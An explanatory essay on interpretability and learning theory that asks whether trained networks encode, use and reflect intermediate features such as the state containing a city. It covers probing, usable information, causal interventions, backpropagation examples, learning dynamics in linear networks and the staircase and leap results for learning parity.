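# Do fine-tuned neural networks have the intermediate features a task requires?

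## What does it mean for a network to have an intermediate feature?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a training procedure sets through repeated small corrections. Nobody writes out the steps of the calculation, but many tasks are easiest to solve in steps. To answer "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", most people would first work out that the state is Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, and a training set of questions and answers would not label it. When a network's internal activity encodes an intermediate result like this, the network has an intermediate feature. Researchers try to establish which intermediate features a trained network has, and whether further training on a narrower task adds new ones or uses those already present.

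### Layers, activations and training

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. These numbers are activations, and the whole list at one layer is a hidden state, which one can picture as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write the chain as

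$$h_1 = f_0(x), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = f_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad p(y \mid x) = f_L(h_L)$$

where $x$ is the input, $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to each possible answer $y$.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a hidden state for each token and predicts the token that comes next. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe its two main components: attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process information within each position. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update at one layer as

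$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the total after the attention layer has made its addition. Because components add to the total instead of replacing it, something that an early layer writes there, such as the state in which Dallas lies, can stay available to later layers.

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token in a large body of general text and each error slightly changes its parameters. This produces the base model. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a narrower task. In supervised fine-tuning, the training data contain the desired answers, and the model is trained to make them more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader (a person or a program) scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

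Either kind of fine-tuning can change all the parameters, but engineers often save memory by freezing the pretrained ones and training low-rank adapters beside them. For a $d \times d$ weight matrix $W$, the adapter adds a product $BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Whether engineers train all the parameters or only adapters, the training signal for the Dallas question is the word "Austin" or a score for producing it. The signal includes "Texas" only if somebody writes the reasoning into the training text.

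### A step between the input and the answer

A task has an intermediate step if one can write it as

$$y = g(z(x))$$

Here $x$ is the city in the question, $z(x)$ is the state that contains it, and $g$ maps a state to its capital. The function $z$ discards much of the information in $x$. It maps Dallas, Houston and El Paso all to "Texas", and $g$ then gives the same capital whichever of them the question named.

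The formula describes one way of doing the task, and a network may use another. A table that pairs every city directly with a capital gives the same answers without including any states. But such a table grows quickly as more kinds of question are added. For 1,000 cities and ten different facts about each city's state, it needs 10,000 entries, whereas the two-step route needs 1,000 entries to match cities to states and 500 for ten facts about each of fifty states. This is a reason to expect the intermediate step in a network that handles many such questions, but it doesn't prove that the step is there. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned modular addition (adding as on a clock face) using a Fourier transform, where a person would carry digits. Researchers understood the method only after the network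 had learned it. So "the features that a task requires" always means the features required by a particular way of solving it.

Lindsey and colleagues concede that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". In the broad sense, a feature is a property of the input that a network's activations encode, often as a direction in activation space. The further the hidden state lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues define the term more strictly, requiring that a feature's activation both predict the presence of a concept and have a causal bearing on it. One condition can hold without the other, and much of the disagreement over what networks "have" comes from conflating the two, so it is safer to use the broad sense and state the causal claim separately.

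### Why containing the information is not enough

It is tempting to define having a feature as containing information about it. That definition fails for a mathematical reason. The usual measure is mutual information,

$$I(Z; X) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the state before one sees the question and $H(Z \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The city settles the state, so $H(Z \mid X) = 0$, and the bare text of the question already holds all the information there is about $Z$. It makes no difference that a reader who has never heard of Dallas could do nothing with it. A hidden layer $h$ then computes its state from the text and from nothing else. For any such deterministic computation the data-processing inequality holds:

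$$I(Z; h(X)) \le I(Z; X)$$

No layer, however well trained, holds more information about the state than the question did.

A network's hidden states also generally hold no less information about a feature than the input does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* about BERT, an early transformer, and grammatical properties such as parts of speech. They assumed that no two sentences produce the same hidden states. Then one could in principle recover the sentence from the states, so the states hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does.

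Later work strongly supports this assumption. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token of a standard transformer language model. The proof assumes smooth components, randomly drawn starting parameters and a finite number of ordinary training steps. Someone could deliberately break the result, for instance by giving two words identical vectors. In billions of comparisons on six language models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same hidden state. Recovering the text can still be laborious. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) attributes the difficulty entirely to computing the answer efficiently, since only one answer exists.

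The theorem covers networks at the start of training, so even a transformer with random parameters holds complete information about which state contains Dallas. If holding this information were enough to have the feature, every network would have every feature.

What training can change is how accessible the information is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, compare it to an encrypted message. The message holds all the information about its sender's plans, and somebody without the key learns nothing from it. Decryption adds no information in the standard sense but makes the plans readable. To capture this, the paper fixes a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers, for example all linear ones, and measures how much the best reader in that family gains from seeing $X$:

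$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X)$$

The two $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ terms are the smallest average prediction errors (measured as negative log-probability) that a reader in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach without $X$ and with $X$. If the family contains every possible reader, the quantity is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information. For example, a layer creates usable information when it turns "Dallas" into an easily read "Texas".

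Measurements also show that information can be present in a network's states but hard to extract. Pimentel and colleagues trained readers to find parts of speech in eleven languages, once from BERT's hidden states and once from simple vectors that ignore context. In theory, BERT's states cannot do worse than the simple vectors, because they determine the word and hence its vector. But they did worse in six of the eleven languages, by as much as 4.2% in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the right reader from a finite training set. They still recommend using the most powerful reader available to estimate mutual information, but they conclude that the field should turn to ease of extraction. They don't define ease of extraction, and they note a lack of attempts to do so, with the proposal of Xu and colleagues as a possible exception.

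If we define a feature by whether a reader can extract it from the hidden states, the answer depends on which readers we allow. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and used an MLP, a nonlinear reader, to produce the answer from the hidden states. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear reader of the same hidden states reached about 20%. In other training runs that differed only in their random seed, the network arranged its numbers in a circle, and the linear reader succeeded too. A sensible standard is to allow readers about as simple as the operations that the network's later layers use to read the hidden state. In a transformer, those operations begin with a linear map, which is a fair argument for linear readers but doesn't prove that they find everything.

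### Decodable, used, reflected in the answers

Saying that a network has the intermediate feature $z$ can mean three different things. To state them, we split the network at some layer, where $h(x)$ is the hidden state and $F(h(x))$ is the answer the remaining layers produce from it.

1. The feature is decodable if some simple reader $r$ recovers it on inputs that played no part in fitting $r$: $\; r(h(x)) \approx z(x)$.
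2. The feature is used if changing the hidden state so that it encodes another value $z'$, and leaving the rest alone, moves the output to the answer that goes with $z'$: $\; F(h_{z \to z'}(x)) = g(z')$.
3. The feature is reflected in the answers if the model correctly answers questions that turn on it: $\; F(h(x)) = g(z(x))$.

For the Dallas question, the first claim means that a probe, a simple model trained to read the activations, can detect "Texas" in them. How researchers fit and check the probe matters a great deal. The second means that overwriting "Texas" with "California" changes the answer to "Sacramento", as happened when Lindsey and colleagues made that swap inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The third means that the model answers "Austin" and also correctly answers the corresponding questions about Oakland or Miami.

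A network can encode information about a property without using it for the task. Suppose that a network has learned in pretraining to associate Dallas with Texas, and has separately memorised that the answer to questions about capitals and Dallas is "Austin". A probe will find "Texas" in the activations, but if we overwrite it with "California", the network will still answer "Austin", because the memorised link does not depend on the activations that encode "Texas". The same problem arises in neuroscience, where *Use and usability* (2026) argues that well-formatted information in one brain area plays no part in an organism's behaviour if it never reaches the rest of the system. For this reason, philosophers have treated use as a separate condition for representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes Harding's 2023 version, which requires that the information the activations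 bear about a property be "used by system S to perform task D".

This imaginary network also answers correctly, so the third claim can be true even when the second is false. Real models can use both routes at once. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, Lindsey and colleagues found both the path through "Texas" and a shortcut.

The second claim can also hold without the third. Suppose "Texas" is decodable and writing in a strong "California" produces "Sacramento". On the unmodified question, the signal for "Texas" could still be weak and outweighed by an association between Dallas and other large Texan cities, so that the model answers "Houston". The features an experimenter writes in can be stronger than anything that occurs in normal operation, and for some of their swaps Lindsey and colleagues had to strengthen the inserted features further before the output changed.

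A feature the network uses may also have the wrong value. If a network is asked for the capital of the state that contains Michigan City, which is in Indiana, it may encode the state as "Michigan", correctly look up that state's capital, and answer "Lansing". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this error as misrepresentation, which can help explain a wrong output because the rest of the network uses the wrong value.

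The second claim is weak where it says "so that it encodes another value", because somebody has to decide which part of the hidden state encodes Texas. One way is to re-express the hidden state in new coordinates using a reversible function, replace the coordinates assigned to $z$, and convert back. Sutter and colleagues proved that if this function can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions (different inputs give different hidden states, and every output is reachable) any network matches any algorithm. The function can perform computations that the network doesn't. In their experiments, such functions reached a perfect score even on language models with random parameters, in a test that involves naming the recipient of an action. As training progressed, simpler functions became sufficient. Claims that a network uses a feature therefore depend on restricting these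 functions to simple ones, just as claims that a feature is decodable depend on restricting the reader to simple ones, and nobody has a principled rule for how simple is simple enough.

The distinctions matter most when a model fails. If a model answers "Houston" because nothing in its activations separates Texan cities from Californian ones, it has to learn which state each city is in, which may take new data, longer training or a larger network. If "Texas" is present in the activations but doesn't influence the answer, rewording the question or a little fine-tuning may be enough to connect it. Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation. When a model fails a test of whether it can do something dangerous, the failure is reassuring if the model lacks the feature, but if the feature is present and unused, a user with a better prompt may get the answer that the tester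 did not.

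## How do hidden layers learn concepts that nobody specified?

The training data for the Dallas question don't show what value any unit (a single activation) in a hidden layer should have. In perceptrons, an early type of network, engineers avoided this difficulty by setting the feature detectors between input and output by hand. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, showed that a network could learn its own detectors if the training procedure calculated how each hidden unit contributed to the output error.

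### How the output error reaches a hidden unit

Consider a network with one hidden layer. Hidden unit $j$ adds up the inputs $x_i$, each multiplied by a weight $w_{ji}$, and an S-shaped function $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Each output $\hat y_k$ is a weighted sum of the hidden units:

$$a_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i, \qquad h_j = \sigma(a_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j}}, \qquad \hat y_k = \sum_j v_{kj}h_j$$

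If $y_k$ is the correct value of output $k$, the error on one example is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k(\hat y_k - y_k)^2$$

Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient, which is the rate at which $E$ changes as that weight changes. A weight into a hidden unit affects $a_j$, which affects $h_j$, which affects every output. The chain rule multiplies the rates along each of these paths and adds the paths together:

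$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}} = \Big[\sum_k(\hat y_k-y_k)\,v_{kj}\Big]\; h_j(1-h_j)\; x_i$$

The bracket measures how the error would change if $h_j$ rose slightly. The factor $h_j(1-h_j)$ measures how strongly $h_j$ responds to its total input, and $x_i$ limits the change to weights from active inputs. Over many examples, the unit's weights increase for inputs that were active when a higher $h_j$ would have reduced the error. The unit therefore comes to respond to whatever those examples have in common. Training a deeper network repeats the same calculation one layer at a time, from the output back towards the input, which is why the method is called backpropagation.

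A small case shows one update. The inputs are four cities (Dallas, Houston, Oakland and Fresno) with one input unit each, so nothing in the input marks Dallas and Houston as alike. One output should be 1 if the capital of the city's state is Austin, and another should be 1 if that state borders Louisiana. The single hidden unit starts with input weights of 0, which give it an activation of 0.5 for every city, and with output weights of 0.4 and 0.2. The outputs are therefore 0.2 and 0.1 for every city. For Dallas both should be 1, and the bracket comes to

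$$(0.2-1)(0.4) + (0.1-1)(0.2) = -0.32 - 0.18 = -0.50$$

Multiplying by $0.5 \times 0.5$ gives a gradient of −0.125. With a step size (learning rate) of 1, the weight from Dallas rises to 0.125, and the weight from Houston does the same. For Oakland and Fresno both outputs should be 0, the bracket is 0.10, and their weights fall to −0.025. The unit's activation is now about 0.531 for the Texan cities and 0.494 for the Californian ones. None of the correct outputs named a state, but the unit has begun to encode one. (The output weights change in the same step; leaving them fixed keeps the arithmetic short.)

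The starting weights influence which unit learns which property. If this unit's output weights had started out negative, it would have become less active for Texan cities, which encodes the same property with the sign reversed. Training starts from small random weights because two hidden units with identical weights would receive identical updates and never differ.

Some tasks can't be done without a hidden layer. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its centre. No single input is evidence either way. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, the network had found a solution that nobody had suggested to it, using two hidden units. In each unit, the weights on mirror-image positions had equal size and opposite sign, so the weighted inputs from a symmetrical row cancelled to zero. The weights on each side of the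 centre were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gave each of the eight possible half-rows a different total that only its mirror image could cancel.

### Hinton's family trees

In the symmetry task, one can list every possible input. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, asked whether a network would discover concepts that also let it answer questions missing from its training data. He drew up an English and an Italian family tree, each with twelve people and the same shape. Twelve relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece) yielded 104 facts. Given a person and a relation, the network had to activate the output units for everyone who fitted. For Colin and "aunt", it had to activate the units for both of his aunts.

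Each person and each relation had its own input unit, so the inputs contained no hint of age, family or nationality. The 24 person units fed into a layer of only six units, and the 12 relation units fed into six others. Both groups of six fed into a central layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 outputs, one per person. After Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes, every correct output was above 0.8 and every other output was below 0.2.

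He then inspected the weights from the people to their six encoding units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most units ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same code as the Italian in the corresponding position. What the network learned about one family tree could therefore carry over to the other.

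The narrow layer alone doesn't explain this, because six on-off units allow 64 patterns, enough to give 24 people arbitrary codes. But the later layers have to compute answers from these codes for all twelve relations, and some codes make that much easier. Hinton's example is the rule that if person 1 is old and the relation requires two people of the same age, person 2 is old too. A single unit in the central layer can apply this rule to many facts if the person code makes age explicit. With arbitrary codes, it would have to handle each old person separately. Every fact the rule covers contributes to the gradient on the age unit.

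The four held-out facts tested whether the network had learned such rules. Hinton ran the experiment twice from different random weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. Eight answers are a small sample, but direct associations between people would have favored wrong answers, because in training the person in each held-out question had appeared with other answers and never with the correct one. The result is evidence that the network used the features, although Hinton identified them by reading the weights and did not change the features' values to see whether the answers changed.

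### Why broad distinctions come first

Backpropagation explains how a hidden unit can acquire a concept, but not which concepts appear early in training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out which ones do in a simplified network without the S-shaped function. Its output is $\hat y = W^2W^1x$, where $W^1$ and $W^2$ are the two layers' weight matrices. A single matrix could compute the same output, but the second layer changes the course of learning.

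Suppose that the inputs are items, such as a canary or an oak, and the outputs are their properties. Saxe and colleagues split the table of correlations between items and properties into modes with a standard tool, the singular value decomposition:

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha (v^\alpha)^T$$

Each mode is one distinction in the data. The vector $v^\alpha$ gives each item's position along that distinction (for example, animals on the positive side and plants on the negative), $u^\alpha$ shows which properties go with it, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ measures how much of the table the mode accounts for.

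With small initial weights and uncorrelated inputs, the network learns each mode independently. Let $a$ be the strength with which it has learned one mode so far. This is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second, and the gradient on each contains the other as a factor, just as the bracket above contained $v_{kj}$. When the two weights are equal, it follows that

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0}$$

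where $a_0$ is the starting value and $\tau$ is a time scale that shrinks as the learning rate rises. Growth is proportional to $a$ itself, so a mode that starts near zero barely moves for a while, then rises quickly and levels off at $s$. From a small start $\varepsilon$, the time to come within $\varepsilon$ of the final value is

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

Doubling a mode's strength halves the time it takes to learn, apart from the slowly varying logarithm. By contrast, a network with a single layer of weights takes time $\tau\ln(s/\varepsilon)$ to learn a mode of strength $s$, so it learns all its modes at nearly the same time.

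A small table, adapted from one that Saxe and colleagues use, makes this concrete:

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each item has three properties, two of which it shares with the other member of its kingdom and one with each member of the other. The squared strength of the animal–plant mode is therefore $3+2-1-1=3$, and that of the canary–salmon mode is $3-2=1$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and the corrections from all four items added together on each pass, the formulas give:

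| Mode | Strength $s$ | Learning time, two layers | Learning time, one layer | Share learned by $2.5\tau$, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | $3.0\tau$ | $7.9\tau$ | over 99% |
| Animal or plant | 1.73 | $4.3\tau$ | $7.5\tau$ | 77% |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | $6.9\tau$ | $6.9\tau$ | 13% |
| Oak or rose | 1 | $6.9\tau$ | $6.9\tau$ | 13% |

At time $2.5\tau$ the two-layer network separates animals from plants quite well but hardly separates the canary from the salmon. Because the canary flies and both are animals, the network's output for "the salmon flies" has temporarily risen from near 0 to about 0.38, although the correct value is 0. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to young children's belief that worms have bones.

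Nonlinear networks can show the same order. Saxe and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which a nonlinear network separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) examines ResNet152, an image classifier trained on over a million photographs. During training, its outputs separated animals from objects before they separated the fine classes. The trained network's layers followed a similar order, with two clusters for animals and objects at layer 97 and clusters for the final classes around layer 140.

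The order also depends on the training method. Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020), in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, used a range of learning rules to train linear networks on a hierarchy of eight plants and animals. Many rules brought the error to zero, but only some, including ordinary gradient descent, led the networks to learn the broad distinctions clearly before the fine ones.

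For language, the relevant table records which words occur together. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that words closer together in a hierarchy of concepts co-occur more often. They proved that, in an idealised version of this pattern, the strongest modes separate broad branches and weaker ones separate finer branches. The vectors that Google's Gemma 2B language model uses to score possible next words had much the same arrangement. Their result doesn't show when the model learned each mode. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) addresses timing by showing that a simplified model learns concepts with larger singular values faster during next-token training. This supports the ordering as a tendency in language models, but doesn't predict when a particular model will learn each concept.

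### Why predicting text yields reusable features

The network learns a feature sooner when the feature improves more predictions. The animal–plant mode is strong partly because several properties depend on it. If we add one more property that both animals have and one more that both plants have, the mode's strength rises from $\sqrt3$ to $\sqrt5$ and its learning time falls from $4.3\tau$ to about $3.4\tau$. The canary–salmon mode still takes $6.9\tau$ to learn.

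The number of predictions can also decide whether a network learns a category at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ properties, hidden among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties with random noise. Whether a linear network can recover it depends on a single quantity,

$$C = \text{SNR}\,\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}$$

where SNR (the signal-to-noise ratio) measures how much more reliably the properties occur inside the category than outside it. If $C$ is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category. With an SNR of 1, forty items that share forty properties are enough in a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, where $C$ is about 1.26. With only twenty shared properties $C$ would be about 0.63, and the category would be lost in the noise.

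Pretraining on text supplies a vast number of predictions. The next word serves as the correct answer at every position, so nobody has to label anything. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, counts this as supervised learning whose labels come from a trivial transformation of the data. If a language model scores each possible next token $k$ by comparing the final hidden state $h$ with a vector $u_k$, and $p_k$ is the probability it gives to that token, the gradient on the hidden state is

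$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,u_k$$

where $L$, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, and $y_k$ is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. This is the bracket from the two-layer network again, with one term for each token in the vocabulary instead of two terms for Austin and Louisiana. Backpropagation carries the gradient down through the layers and, through attention, to earlier words in the text.

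When a document mentions Dallas, information about the state helps a model predict later text, such as the names of other cities, references to state law and the name of a governor. Each of these predictions contributes to the gradient that makes "Texas" available in the hidden states, and the contributions accumulate over billions of words. A memorised link from Dallas to one particular fact receives gradient only when that fact comes up. Pretraining therefore tends to produce features with many uses, and a later task is likely to need some of them because people set tasks about the same things they write about.

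A feature that pretraining has already built also takes less time to strengthen in later training. In the linear model, a mode of strength 1 takes about $3.5\tau$ to reach half its final strength if it starts at 0.001, and about $1.1\tau$ if it starts at 0.1. This assumes that the existing weights line up with the new task's modes, which the theory cannot guarantee for a real pretrained network.

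Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) gave an early demonstration in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 hidden units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. A recurrent network reads text one step at a time and updates a single hidden state as it goes. The network received no labels showing whether reviews were favourable, but a reviewer's opinion affects word choice throughout the rest of the review.

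To test the hidden states, Radford and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to them, with a penalty that favours using few units, and found that one unit stood out. On film reviews from IMDB, a single threshold on that unit separated positive from negative reviews with 92.30% accuracy. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, so almost everything the network had retained about sentiment was in that one unit. On another collection of film reviews, a classifier using the network's features needed only a few hundred labelled sentences to beat all previous results, some of which had relied on thousands.

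Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. The network wrote favourable reviews when the value was 1 and negative ones when it was −1, though the negative reviews sometimes included favourable sentences. So the feature could be decoded from the network, and the network also used it, at least when generating reviews.

The same experiment showed that reuse has limits. On Yelp reviews of businesses, increasing the number of labelled examples ten-thousandfold improved accuracy by little more than one percentage point. With all the labels, the classifier reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used common words and phrases. Radford and colleagues suggest this is partly because hospitality, location and atmosphere matter in reviews of businesses but don't come up in reviews of products. They had chosen Amazon reviews because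 these resembled their intended sentiment task. Their result is therefore strong evidence that prediction can produce a concept nobody labelled, but weaker evidence that the concept will suit an arbitrary task.

### What the training signal leaves open

Gradient descent produces features that lower the loss, and these may not be concepts that a person would name. In Hinton's family-tree network, he found that none of the six units that encoded the person in the question represented that person's sex, even though sex matters a great deal in family relations. Each of the twelve relations already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the person in the question added nothing. One of the six units that encoded the relation represented the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that adding the relation "spouse", which doesn't fix the answer's sex, would have created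 pressure to encode the sex of the person in the question.

A learned concept also doesn't have to occupy a unit of its own. In the linear theory, rotating the hidden layer's coordinates and undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Saxe and colleagues found that two networks trained on the same data from different small random weights had quite different individual units but nearly the same pattern of similarities between items. Single units that represent a concept, like the one for sentiment, are therefore not guaranteed, and a search for features has to allow for directions that span many units.

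A simple feature can also make a better one harder to learn. Theodosis, in *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, describes two artificial datasets that a network could represent equally easily. In one, a straight line separates most of the examples correctly. Training quickly settles on that line and then has great difficulty finding the more complicated rule that would classify the rest. Other tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, offer no simple feature, and a hidden unit may receive almost no useful gradient.

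## When does training fail to find the features a task needs?

A small hidden layer can compute the parity of a string of bits (whether it contains an odd number of ones), but training may take a very long time to find the weights that do it. Parity is easier to analyse if one writes each one as −1 and each zero as +1, so that the product of the bits is −1 when the number of ones is odd and +1 otherwise. One can then work out by hand what the gradient contains at the start of training, and compare parity with a task that looks just as complicated but is much easier to learn.

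### Products and staircases

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two targets:

$$y = x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

Each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The network also receives many irrelevant inputs, so it has to find the three that matter.

Take a hidden unit $h = \sigma(a)$ with $a = b + \sum_i w_ix_i$ and output weight $v$. Backpropagation gives the weight from input $i$ the gradient

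$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_i} = -v\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat y)\,\sigma'(a)\,x_i\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs and $\sigma'(a)$ is the slope of the unit's response. If every input weight starts at zero, the slope and the prediction $\hat y$ are the same for every input, and the gradient is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[y\,x_i]$, the correlation between that input and the answer. For the product, $\mathbb{E}[y\,x_1] = \mathbb{E}[x_2x_3] = 0$, because $x_1$ multiplied by itself is always 1. The other correlations follow in the same way:

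| Correlation of $y$ with | $y = x_1x_2x_3$ | $y = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1x_3$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2x_3$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | 1 |

When the task is to compute the product, a unit that encodes only part of it, such as $x_1x_2$, predicts the answer no better than a unit that encodes nothing.

For the sum, $w_1$ gets a gradient immediately, and its growth changes what the other weights receive. Suppose that $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-a})$, that $b=1$, and that $w_1$ has reached 0.5. The unit's slope is now about 0.149 when $x_1=1$ and 0.235 when $x_1=-1$, which one can write as $0.192 - 0.043x_1$. The signal for $w_2$ is therefore

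$$0.192\,\mathbb{E}[y\,x_2] - 0.043\,\mathbb{E}[y\,x_1x_2] = -0.043$$

The signal for $w_2$ was zero before $w_1$ moved. It is now nonzero, and its sign only determines the direction in which $w_2$ moves. The signal for $w_3$ stays zero until $w_2$ has moved too. The slope then contains a term in $x_1x_2$, and $w_3$ starts to move through the correlation with $x_1x_2x_3$, so each term of the sum helps training find the next.

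Real networks start from small random weights, so the gradient for the product isn't exactly zero. The slope contains a small $x_2x_3$ term proportional to $w_2w_3$. With $d$ inputs and starting weights of about $1/\sqrt d$, the signal for $w_1$ is roughly $1/d$, while the signal for an irrelevant input's weight is roughly $1/d^2$. When $d=100$, the signal for $w_1$ is about 0.01. An average over $n$ random examples fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt n$, so the signal stands out from the noise only after on the order of 10,000 examples. For a product of five inputs, the same reasoning gives 100 million.

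### How far the target leaps

One can write any function of ±1 inputs as a weighted sum of products. Let $S_1,\dots,S_m$ be the sets of inputs that appear together in those products. The function has the merged-staircase property if one can order the sets so that each adds at most one new input:

$$|S_i \setminus (S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})| \le 1$$

The sum above has the property, and so does $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$, since every input in the long product first appears alone. But $x_1+x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ lacks it, because $x_3x_4$ introduces two inputs at once.

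Abbe and his co-authors proved that a two-layer network can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to $d$ only if the function has this property. They also proved that the network can learn every function with the property from that many examples, except for a vanishingly small set with special coefficients. The proofs cover very wide networks trained on each example once. Any method that fits weights to a fixed set of features needs on the order of $d^3$ examples or features for either target, so the staircase is easier only for methods that can change their features.

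The same researchers then extended the idea to functions without the property. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the leap of a function as the largest number of new inputs that one has to add at once, under the best possible ordering of its products:

$$\text{Leap} = \min_{\text{orderings}}\;\max_i\; |S_i \setminus (S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})|$$

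They conjecture that training takes about $d^{\max(\text{Leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps if each step uses a fresh example. Each step also has to compute a gradient over $d$ inputs, so the total computing time is about $d^{\max(\text{Leap},\,2)}$. For 100 inputs, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the conjecture gives:

| Target | Leap | Steps | Steps when $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | $d$ | 100 |
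| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | $d^2$ | 10,000 |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | $d^3$ | 1,000,000 |
| $x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 2 | $d$ | 100 |

Including a partial step in the target can speed up training. In the last two rows, adding $x_1x_2$ makes the target a longer formula but cuts the predicted training time by a factor of 10,000.

The researchers proved a narrower result. Their theorem covers a representative class of functions of Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs and a two-layer network with smooth units, trained one layer at a time with the weights constrained after each step. They also proved that algorithms that learn only from correlations between the answer and chosen functions of the input can't improve on this kind of scaling. The claim for ±1 inputs, deeper networks and ordinary training remains a conjecture, with some experimental support. In one experiment with 100 inputs, the target was the sum of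 $x_1$ and the products of the first 5, first 9 and first 14 inputs. The network learned the terms one after another, and the error stayed flat before each new one.

### Hidden progress

A long flat stretch in the error looks like a failed training run. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied what happens during this stretch on sparse parity, a task where the answer is the product of $k$ of the $n$ inputs. They used $n$ up to 30 and $k$ of two, three or four. They trained ordinary two-layer networks, a small transformer and several unusual designs, including one with a single unit whose activation function is a sine wave.

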